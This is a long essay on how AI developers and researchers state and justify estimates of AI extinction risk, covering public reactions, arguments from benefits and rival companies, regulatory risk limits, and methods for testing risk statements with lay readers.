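The table leaves out dread because it mainly predicts fear. If every group feared AI equally but people were angrier when the speaker continued developing it, dread couldn't fully explain their anger.

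People might be less angry at the head who stopped because they admire her for stopping. A seventh group should therefore read the 20% estimate from a professor who has never built AI. If people were as calm about the professor as about the head who stopped, but angry at the head who continued, continuing would explain the difference.

The experiment would need to be large, because the most informative result is a difference between two differences. Suppose continuing raises anger more at 20% than at 1%, and the extra rise is a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers (*d* = 0.2). Each group would need about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 784 people to give an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance threshold. Seven groups would need almost 5,500 people, somewhat more than the largest of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines.

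Testing the taboo trade-off and betrayal explanations would take a second experiment, in which the speaker always continues developing AI and always puts the risk at 20%. Some participants would read that she continues in order to make money, and others that she hopes to cure diseases. Separately, half would read that she founded the company to make AI safe, and half that it began as an ordinary software business. If people object mainly to trading lives for money, the hope of cures should make them less angry. If they feel betrayed, they should be angrier when she founded the company to make AI safe.

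## How developers explain going ahead and what critics answer

The heads of AI companies rarely say outright that they accept a certain chance of catastrophe. When asked why they keep building, they usually answer that AI could do enormous good, or that less careful people would build it anyway. These answers need different evidence. If the benefits justify the risk, they do so whoever builds AI, whereas the worry about careless rivals could make it right for a company to continue even if the total risk is far too high.

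### The benefits

Dario Amodei gave his best-known figure at an Axios conference on 17 September 2025. *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

He didn't specify an event or a time period. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely. Axios described the question as being about AI destroying humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the bad outcome a "society-ending disaster" but also included serious misuse of AI, which many people could survive.

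TechRadar's reporter added that Amodei believes the benefits outweigh the risks. That may well be his view, but neither article quotes him saying so. He only mentioned a good possible outcome alongside a bad one. The reporter also thought Amodei spoke "blithely", and compared the risk to a car with a one-in-four chance of exploding whenever you turned the key. You might start walking more, the reporter wrote, while Amodei would become a mechanic and check the car first. The comparison favors Amodei because it leaves out the risk to the public, since a mechanic can check a car in an empty garage without endangering anyone else.

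Elon Musk has come closer to saying he accepts the risk. In July 2025, after releasing a new model, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". A person can take that attitude towards his own death, but it doesn't explain why other people should share the risk.

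Neither man offered a calculation. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who doesn't build AI and isn't defending anyone who does, offers one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that advanced AI would raise consumption by 10% a year but carry a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use, and asks how long people should keep using it.

Judging by what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, or about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, so people should continue. As they get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a little extra consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the whole 10% gain.

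How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma), which also describes how much people dislike risk.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last doubling (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
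| Half as much as the last (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people in all three rows should never switch the AI on, because the cost is 12% of consumption from the start and they gain only 10%. Jones admits that both yearly risks are "completely made up", so a developer can't cite the 33% as an acceptable level. The more useful result is that a person has to be able to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2% to know whether to run the AI for forty years or not at all.

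Health matters more than wealth in Jones's calculation. When he added the possibility that AI would halve death rates, people who would otherwise have accepted a 4% risk of extinction accepted 25% or more, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his institute, SIEPR. Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already comfortable, but extra years of life are directly comparable with the years they might lose. Developers who want to defend a large risk therefore have a better argument in medicine than in economic growth.

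Population size cancels out of Jones's simple model because everyone gains from growth and everyone loses if the world ends. The model therefore gives the same answer for eight billion people as for one person alone on an island. This is a sensible way to study the trade-off, but it removes the difference between accepting a risk and imposing it. The simple model also treats everyone as identical, which Jones points out is unrealistic. He told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. An entrepreneur with the preferences in the first row would keep going until the risk reached 33%, while someone with the preferences in the second row would want to stop at 4%.

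Poor people might also accept more risk than rich ones, since an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them. People outside the companies would not necessarily all choose caution, though nobody has asked them.

### The surgery comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish existential risk as a research subject, reached a more permissive conclusion than Jones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks developing superintelligence is like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others use. The patient might die in surgery but will probably die within months without it. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that the rest of us will follow within decades unless medicine changes radically.

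His simplest calculation takes the average person to have 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, as it is for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

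(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% is a break-even point, not a risk Bostrom recommends taking. It depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give 1 − 40/60, or 33%. He then considers what happens if people can wait for safer AI, care less about the distant future and value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Under many of these assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers would learn most about safety once they had the real system to study. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less scrupulous developers, and says the results don't imply any particular policy on their own.

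Bostrom says he counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction matters a great deal, because extinction would deprive a living person of a few decades or, at most, some centuries of life, but would prevent later generations from living at all. He notes in a footnote that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

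Bostrom also recognizes that living people's interests conflict. Other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, and the young and comfortable a later one. He weighs these interests against one another, as a planner would. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom has "not a word about consent". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this elitist and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody builds superintelligence. A reader of the LessWrong post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* made a similar point about Bostrom's surgery analogy, in which a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's own wishes. Besides wanting to live longer, people may want the world to continue or their children to have happy lives.

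A real patient can refuse the operation, and his refusal affects nobody else. To match AI, the operation would have to cure or kill every patient in the hospital at once, including those who came in with a sprained ankle. Bostrom could answer that the patients with sprained ankles gain too, since they will also die one day. His strongest reply would be that a pause also imposes something on people without their consent, because some of them will die waiting for a cure. Asking for everyone's permission therefore can't settle the matter, since no choice has it. But most people think killing somebody is worse than failing to rescue him, and even someone who disagrees may think that a few company heads shouldn't be the ones to decide.

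Surgery is therefore the better comparison for explaining the benefits, while Russell's version of Russian roulette is better for explaining consent. A speaker who uses either should say whether she is explaining the benefits or consent.

### A taxi at an opening bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers a family a jump across a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 at the time, and lists three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, the possible benefit and loss are both vastly greater, and the taxi driver asks the passengers before taking the risk.

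Häggström thinks all three should make Altman more careful than the driver. The first and third plainly do. The second is less clear, because five minutes is a trivial gain and a cure for cancer is not, so the taxi comparison makes the decision look easier than it is. OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards, and it didn't cause the deaths Häggström feared. That doesn't show he was wrong to worry, since survival would have been by far the most likely result even at a 2% risk.

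Häggström takes the 2% figure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wouldn't halt AI development for an extinction risk below that level because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls this kind of personal limit a "Faust parameter". Häggström declines to give his own and warns against applying any such limit to each release separately. If each new model carries a 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives 35 of them is 0.98^35, or about 49%. Since several companies release models every year, a limit that sounds strict for a single product could permit a catastrophe within a decade or so.

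Häggström admits that consent is hard to apply here. In medicine, each patient can say no, but if each of eight billion people could veto a technology, nobody could introduce one that affected everyone, and much of our wealth would not exist. Without a veto, some people will bear the risk against their will. He therefore asks for collective consent, a much weaker demand than individual consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

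### The argument from worse rivals

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. In a March 2025 interview, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei explained that if AI was going to matter so much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it". Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to an AFP report in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall.

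Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is 10% if a certain careful company exists and 10.5% if it doesn't.

| Whose model causes the catastrophe | If the company doesn't exist | If it exists |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | 0% | 2% |
| Another company's | 10.5% | 8% |
| Total | 10.5% | 10% |

The head of the company says that she lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but a listener hears that she is imposing a 10% risk on him. The 10% is the total risk that the whole industry creates, and the half point is how much lower that total is with her company than without it. Even if the listener accepts her figures, he may dislike the 2%, much as people disliked the small risk of being killed by their own airbag.

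She can also be right about the half point even if the industry as a whole is behaving indefensibly. Suppose a man who has drunk three beers drives a bus because the only other volunteer has drunk six. The passengers are safer with him than with the other volunteer, but they will still want to know why anyone is driving the bus at all.

The comparison with a world where the company is absent and everyone else carries on may also be wrong, because governments might be more willing to slow the others down if the company stopped publicly and said why. The forecaster Anna, from the earlier example, thought a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 3.75%, a drop of 6.25 percentage points. On figures like hers, stopping would make up for losing the company's whole contribution of 0.5 points if it made a slowdown about eight percentage points more likely (0.08 × 6.25 = 0.5). But stopping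 might have no such effect, and politicians could equally conclude that the problem had gone away.

### What would support the half point

To justify her claim, the head of the company would need to know which companies would hire her researchers and serve her customers if hers closed, and how much more dangerous their models would be. She would have to subtract the harm her company does by speeding up the race, since each strong new model gives rivals a reason to hurry. She could add something for the safety methods rivals copy from her company and the laws it helps to pass.

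Outsiders can't check the result, and it isn't clear that insiders can either, because nobody can observe the world in which the company never existed. Even if we could rerun history, we would need about 58,000 worlds with the company and 58,000 without it to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% risk from a 10.5% risk at the usual 5% significance threshold. That difference is also tiny compared with the uncertainty about the total risk, which Anna put anywhere from under 1% to more than 50%.

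Much of the claim depends on the company's safety research, where the evidence is especially thin. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models proposals to slow AI down, assuming that safety research gradually lowers the danger, but points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that it is rational for selfish developers who value their own survival to accept more risk than is best for humanity. If so, such research could even do harm indirectly, by making AI somewhat safer and so persuading them to release it sooner.

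Some consequences of the argument are easier to check. A company that races only because others do should want rules that bind all of them, and should be ready to stop if its rivals verifiably stop. In July 2026, Amodei joined the industry employees' call for a coordinated slowdown, according to Prothom Alo. This is consistent with his believing the argument, but it is weak evidence that his company makes the world safer, because a company could sincerely want a slowdown and still speed up the race until one happens.

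The argument is also stronger against one company pausing alone than against a short pause by every American company. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if the leading country's developers halted, their closest foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. If that is roughly right, American companies could all pause for a few months without losing the lead to China, but a company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors much sooner.

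Häggström objects to the reasoning itself. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could say that it was making a dangerous race safer, but the race has grown from one company to four, and they can't all be the most careful. It is quite possible that each founder was right to trust themselves more than the others and that together they increased the danger. Häggström accepts that fear of rivals explains what the companies do, but he doesn't think it excuses them. He compares their behavior to always cheating in a game where everyone would do better by cooperating.

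Jacob Coxon accepts part of the companies' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. A reporter who had interviewed him said in the broadcast transcribed in OPB's *AI fears* that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Within months he had decided that no private company could build AI safely while competing with others. On this view, the careful company's half point may be real but is the wrong thing to argue about, because only governments can change the 10%.

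### Whether the dangerous part is necessary

Cal Newport thinks both justifications fail because companies could provide most of the benefits without the danger. He distinguishes the coding assistants that millions of programmers use from a much narrower group of AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. The agents that worry him have hacking tools, a model without its usual safeguards, few limits on what they may do, and days to work unsupervised. Newport wants companies to stop developing these agents and claims that stopping would have "essentially zero impact" on their projected revenue.

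Newport adds in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the programs that study proteins and drive cars owe little to large language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't stop progress in medicine or transport. If he is right, Jones and Bostrom are weighing the risk against benefits that people could get without taking it.

But Newport gives no figures for the revenue, and companies pay well for agents that can work alone for a long time. His proposal also doesn't answer the argument about rivals. One of his readers replied that companies have to test what their models can do in this form, because criminals and hostile states will use them that way regardless. Newport is also confident that superintelligence is many key inventions away. In response, the same reader pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the best models scored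 under 2% early in 2026. By September they had solved it with one of the organisers' two test set-ups, though they scored much lower with the other. Such a jump makes it rash to plan on slow progress, even though solving a reasoning test isn't superintelligence.

Many angry listeners demand that developers either stop building AI or stop warning about it. A company could meet that demand by ending its warnings, but everyone would be in as much danger as before and less informed about it. The demand makes sense as a complaint about inconsistency, but critics who care about the risk should press developers only to stop building AI.

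### The charge that warnings are marketing

In conversations about p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, someone usually suggests that the companies don't believe their own warnings. The reasoning is that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, which makes it attractive to investors. Anthropic's planned share sale could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios.

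The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the warnings serve to keep regulators away from present harms. Whereas tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more research into whether smoking was dangerous, he says, AI companies talk about enormous future dangers, which make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the companies can control what they have made. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but that none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement on extinction that company heads had signed, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

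This sequence shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies, but not that the companies gave them for that reason. Kayser-Bril concedes that he has no evidence of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. The failed moratorium fits his account, but it fits the argument about rivals equally well, since someone who wants everybody to pause may not want to pause alone.

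His comparison with the nuclear industry also raises a difficulty for the view that these warnings are advertising. As he says, nuclear companies always played down the chance of a catastrophe, presumably because frightened people don't want reactors. Frightened people probably wouldn't want AI either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI companies as being "in full panic" because they think the public dislikes AI and hates data centres. A warning could still impress investors, but it would harm the companies if it also alarmed voters.

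If talk of extinction sold AI, the companies with the most to sell should have used it too. But in 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. In *The New Yorker*, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that nearly everyone uses to train AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

Sam Altman's warnings also began before OpenAI had a product to advertise. SIEPR quotes him telling a conference in June 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He then announced that he had just funded a venture in AI safety research, which a cynic could say he was promoting. But by late 2023, when OpenAI had a great deal to sell, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. He became less alarming as the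 commercial stakes rose, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the warnings were marketing.

Evan Hubinger's post would be especially odd as advertising, because few companies try to raise money by saying they don't know how to control their future product. Newport is very angry with the companies, but the more he talks to people connected with them, the more convinced he is that they believe what they say about superintelligence. He now thinks this belief drives much of their recklessness.

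On balance, the evidence suggests that most of the speakers are sincere, and about half of Politico's respondents agreed. The charge of marketing is still reasonable when applied to timing and emphasis. An executive may believe that AI could kill everyone and also notice that saying so before a vote on regulation could help her company. Her motive doesn't affect whether the danger is real. Listeners who suspect marketing can look instead at estimates from academics, who have less to gain.

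### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

Developers seldom compare their estimates with the limits that regulators set for other dangerous activities, presumably because their estimates are far higher. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial risks, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the most that an activity may impose on a member of the public. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year, about 100 times the limit. The ten-year risk would have to be below about 0.1% to stay within it.

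| Who set or proposed the limit | What it limits | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | One person's risk of death from an activity | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Health and Safety Executive | An industrial accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | About 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor |
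| American and European aviation regulators | A fault in an airliner's systems that would cause a fatal crash | About 1 in a billion for each hour of flight |
| AI Futures Project (proposal) | Existential risk from one AI company | For example, 1% a month |

The rows can't be ranked by their numbers alone, because a damaged reactor core may kill nobody and the aviation limit applies separately to each kind of fault. But they roughly show what regulators ask for when an accident would kill dozens or hundreds of people.

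The last row is surprising because it comes from people who want to slow AI down. A risk of 1% a month is about 11% a year, more than a thousand times the British limit, and three companies that each used their full allowance would together create a risk of about 30% a year. In the group's worked example, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if companies go at full speed through the last year and a half of development, so a cap of 1% a month would greatly reduce the risk. Gan calculates that doing safety research first and developing more capable AI later, which is one way of keeping close to the cap, would still leave an 8% chance of catastrophe. The cap is strict compared with an uncontrolled race but very lax compared with not building superintelligence. Any judgment of the careful company's half point depends on the same choice of comparison.

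A good reason not to apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 directly to extinction is that it covers the risk to each individual separately. If an activity exposed all eight billion people to that risk independently, about 800,000 would die each year, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. Regulators already set a separate limit for large accidents, as the second row shows. If we lowered that limit in proportion to the rise in deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. That is lower than the risk from asteroids, so it can't serve as a practical rule, but it suggests that 1 in 10,000 is too generous for extinction.

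Bostrom's argument could justify a higher limit. Safety limits assume that the activity brings ordinary benefits, such as electricity or cheap travel, whereas superintelligence might remove most of the other risks people face. The present figures are still large, though. At 170,000 deaths a day, the average person has about a 0.8% chance of dying in a given year from all causes. An extra 1.05% from AI would more than double that chance, and people would bear the added risk before they saw any of the promised cures.

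A developer may also object that a safety limit applies to calculated risks, whereas p(doom) is a guess. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". But where regulators license a technology, the applicant has to show that it is safe enough. Russell wants governments to license AI as they do aviation and medicine, and Häggström thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is small before they release a model. Under such a rule, a company that couldn't estimate the risk would have to wait.

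Regulators' limits don't tell us what risk the public would accept from AI. Häggström guesses that people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. The 30% threshold that Coleman and colleagues found is about what people prioritize, and a person can find a 5% risk intolerable without making it a top priority. A useful survey would have to describe what people get in return, since the prospect of longer lives made such a difference in Jones's model. It should also ask separately what risk they would take themselves and what risk they would let a company impose on their children.

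## Drafting a statement, testing it and answering questions

After Evan Hubinger answered Jacob Coxon's post, several journalists attributed statements to him that he hadn't written. Anyone who expects to be asked for their p(doom) can prevent some such errors by preparing a statement beforehand. Preparing one takes perhaps two weeks and a few dozen volunteers.

1. State the purpose. A speaker informs people by helping them understand what she believes, warns them by getting them to act against a danger, and persuades them by winning support for something, such as a licensing law.
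2. Write a draft that settles the event, the period and the other items on the checklist for an estimate.
3. Test it on people outside the field, one at a time.
4. Revise it and test it again on new people, because the first group has already worked out what it means. A specialist should check the final wording, since simpler words can introduce mistakes.
5. Prepare answers to the questions that testers asked, and to the hostile ones they were too polite to ask.
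6. Publish the number and its qualifications in the same post or paragraph, and watch how other people repeat them.

Whether a statement succeeds depends on its purpose. If a listener can repeat an estimate accurately but thinks it is nonsense, the speaker has informed him but hasn't won his support for a law. She should admit to herself which of these she wants, because someone who claims to be informing people while trying to persuade them will be tempted to leave out whatever doesn't help her case.

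### Finding out what listeners already believe

People interpret a new message through what they already believe about the subject, which psychologists call their mental model of it. In a 2002 book, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues turned this idea into a method for designing messages about risk. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom explain its four steps in *Assessing what to address in science communication* (2013). (This is the risk researcher Ann Bostrom, not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.) Experts first list what people need to know to make a good decision. Interviewers then find out what people believe now and which words they use. Writers compare the experts' list with the interviews, draft a text that addresses the gaps and misunderstandings, and revise it with readers' help. Finally, researchers run a randomised trial to see whether people who read the text understand more,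 or decide better, than people who didn't.

The interviews start with open questions. In the early 1990s, interviewers studying beliefs about global warming began by saying "tell us about climate change". People talked about spray cans, carbon dioxide and the hole in the ozone layer, but rarely about energy use. An interviewer who began by asking about power stations would have suggested the connection to energy use, and so would not have learned that people rarely made it themselves. Interviewers must also avoid correcting people, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say is especially difficult for experts.

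Ten to fifteen interviews often reveal the most common beliefs. If three people in ten share a misreading, an interviewer who talks to 15 people has a 99.5% chance of meeting at least one person who holds it. If one person in ten shares it, the chance is 79%. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against focus groups for this work, because people in a group tend to keep quiet about beliefs the others don't share.

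For a statement about AI, the interviewer could begin with "Tell me what you've heard about the dangers of AI" and not mention extinction until the other person brings it up or has nothing more to say. Many listeners will probably think of a film. Coxon told CBS News that AI development doesn't look very different from *The Terminator*. Listeners with that picture may fear armed robots but not a program running in a data centre. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post, claims that most people think programmers write AI models by hand and can therefore control them. One commenter added that talk of rapid progress annoys office workers whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work, because it reminds them of the boss. These are impressions that interviews could confirm or refute.

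The first step is harder for AI than for most subjects. When a flu pandemic threatened in 2005, experts could at least agree to recommend hand-washing and masks. AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that an interviewer can't treat a low estimate as a misunderstanding. She can count it as a mistake only if the listener misunderstands the statement or has a settled fact wrong, such as how companies train their models.

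The method has had some practical successes, including a DVD about sexual health, designed this way, that led to more condom use and fewer infections among the teenage girls who received it. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom also show that plain language can be misunderstood. When surveys asked about "prices in general" to avoid the word "inflation", some people thought of whatever they had recently paid more for, such as petrol. Replacing "existential catastrophe" with "disaster" could cause a similar misunderstanding.

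### A short test with pass marks

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models*, insist that nobody can know how well a message works without finding out how people interpret it. A small test is enough to catch the worst problems. Twenty people outside the field each read the statement once and hand it back, because most of the public won't read it twice. They then answer questions in their own words. The table uses Hubinger's estimate as the example, and its pass marks are suggestions, not research findings.

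| Question | Correct answer | Pass mark out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen? | AI kills everyone, not just some people | 16 |
| By when? | Within about ten years | 16 |
| How likely does the writer think it is? | More than one in ten, but not certain | 16 |
| Whose estimate is it? | The researcher's own, not his company's | 18 |
| Does he mean the AI that people use today? | No, he thinks that risk is low | 16 |
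| What does he want readers to do? | Whatever the draft asks for, or "he didn't say" | 14 |

The mark should be highest for the question of whose estimate it is, because a company can't easily take back a figure once newspapers have attributed it to the company. The tester should also ask people how they feel and whether they think anybody could reduce the risk. The draft needs work if more than two people say that nothing can be done and the speaker doesn't believe that herself.

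None of the questions measures whether readers agree. To find out whether she has persuaded anyone, a speaker needs a comparison group that reads something else.

A test with 20 people gives only a rough result. If 16 answer correctly, the true share among similar readers could be from about 58% to 92%. To show that a new draft raises correct answers from 60% to 80%, a speaker would need about 80 people for each draft, which an online survey company can supply in a day. An employee with only an hour can still read the draft to three friends who don't work in AI and ask them to repeat it.

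### Fear and efficacy information

Communication researcher Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model* gives a central place to efficacy information, which tells people what they can do about a threat. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model to drivers. In the model, a driver who reads a warning first judges how bad a crash would be and how likely he is to have one. If the threat seems serious enough, he then judges whether putting the phone away would prevent a crash (response efficacy) and whether he could manage to do it (self-efficacy). He acts to avoid the danger if he believes both, but if he doubts either, he tries to reduce his fear instead, for example by persuading himself that he can text safely.

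*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists other ways people manage fear, including avoiding the subject, playing it down and rejecting the message. Somebody frightened by a p(doom) might stop reading about AI or decide that the companies made the figure up. But people can also reject the figure because they have thought about it and disagree, so a speaker shouldn't assume that every sceptic is afraid.

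Researchers dispute how much frightening messages achieve. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by *d* = 0.29, a small to medium effect. The effect was larger when messages included efficacy information, but the paper found no circumstances in which messages without it backfired.

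In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were much stricter, accepting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. Just six qualified. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy information changed it only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Peters and colleagues advise against using threats unless a pilot study has shown that the message makes people feel more able to act.

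The two analyses reach different conclusions about whether a threat alone does any good, but both support adding efficacy information. Its effect varies a lot between studies. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, messages had a large effect on intentions (0.81) when they told people how to act and no effect (−0.01) when they didn't. But in a much smaller experiment on exercise, the version without efficacy information did best.

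Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw a flipchart without the message.

Most of this research concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves, as smokers can by quitting. Nobody can protect themselves from superintelligence on their own, so efficacy information about AI has to cover what governments and companies can do and how an ordinary person might influence them. It also has to be true. Promising people that one letter to a politician will make them safe would replace an honest warning with false reassurance.

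Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for ones they have to keep repeating. This favours asking people to write one letter over asking them to change their lives. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05, with a wide margin of error). Extinction is frightening enough already, so a speaker probably gains nothing by describing how everyone would die.

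### Why Coxon's warning left readers unsure what to do

Two days after Coxon resigned, a friend who reports on the arts asked Emily Forlini, an AI reporter at Fortune, for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that Coxon's post gave her no answer.

She complains that Coxon offered no evidence of particular wrongdoing, such as emails or an example of managers ignoring a warning, and that he didn't tell the public how to respond. Efficacy information would help only with the second complaint. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, made the first more sharply, accusing Coxon of "vagueposting" that would lead to "terrible policy".

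Forlini is a little unfair to say that he suggested no legislation, since he mentioned a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he didn't say how a reader could help bring one about.

Coxon appealed directly to researchers at AI companies, urging them to "call for different conditions". The post gave them fairly good efficacy information, since they can speak to their managers or refuse to work on a project. But it got more than 150 million views, which can't have come mainly from AI researchers. Other people online told readers to call their legislators, but a caller also needs to know what to ask for. Coxon could have added a sentence such as "If you don't work in AI, ask your representative whether they would vote for a temporary ban on more capable models."

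A statement that makes one request is better than one that makes ten. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom note that climate experts gave people such long lists of ways to save energy that even keen readers couldn't tell which ones mattered.

Forlini also credits Coxon with giving up his Anthropic shares and thinks his vagueness might make it easier for others to speak, because they won't feel obliged to offer proof. That is an advantage of a short, general warning, but a speaker could keep that advantage and still tell people what to do.

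### Three versions of Hubinger's post

Hubinger's first post could mislead a reader who doesn't know him in several ways. It seems to endorse everything Coxon wrote, and it doesn't make clear whether "we" means Anthropic, its safety researchers or the whole field. He wrote that AI "could" kill everyone and then put "it" at more than 10%, so a careful reader might wonder whether the figure is the chance that AI will kill everyone or only that it will be able to. Shortening the post also risks changing its meaning. Hubinger wrote that "we" didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and in the summary line of Stanciuc's article this became a statement that Anthropic "has no plan yet".

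The three versions below are inventions. Nobody has tested them, and neither Hubinger nor Anthropic has approved them. The first is for a researcher:

> I think there's a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. That's my own estimate, not Anthropic's. I think today's models are low-risk. I'm worried about AI that builds ever smarter AI, and we don't yet have a plan to make that safe.

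This draft is slightly shorter than Hubinger's first post, yet it includes his remark about present models, which he had put in a second post, so a journalist who copies the draft will probably copy the remark too. The draft leaves out his statement that Anthropic is trying its best and his claim that colleagues share the belief, which was important evidence and much of the reason the post was news. "We" is still unclear in the last sentence, because only Hubinger knows whether he meant the company or the field. The draft also includes no request to readers, though he could add one if there is something he actually wants them to do.

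A company would need to say more:

> Evan Hubinger has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. That is his own estimate, and Anthropic has not adopted a figure. We think the risk from our present models is low. We do not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. We are still developing more capable models because we believe less careful companies would lead if we stopped. We would support a law requiring every developer, including us, to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

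The company would have to check that every sentence is true, especially the last. This version separates the employee's estimate from the company's position, and the company says that it is going ahead, so listeners don't have to infer it. Saying so will also make some of them angrier. Others will ask why the company is taking a risk it has no estimate for. Naming an employee in a corporate statement may discourage his colleagues from speaking, so the company should ask him first.

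A news report could begin like this:

> **Anthropic researcher puts chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 at over 10%**
>
> Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, said the figure was his personal view. He thinks the risk from present models is low. Nobody has a way to measure the danger. In a large survey of AI researchers that set no time limit, half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more.

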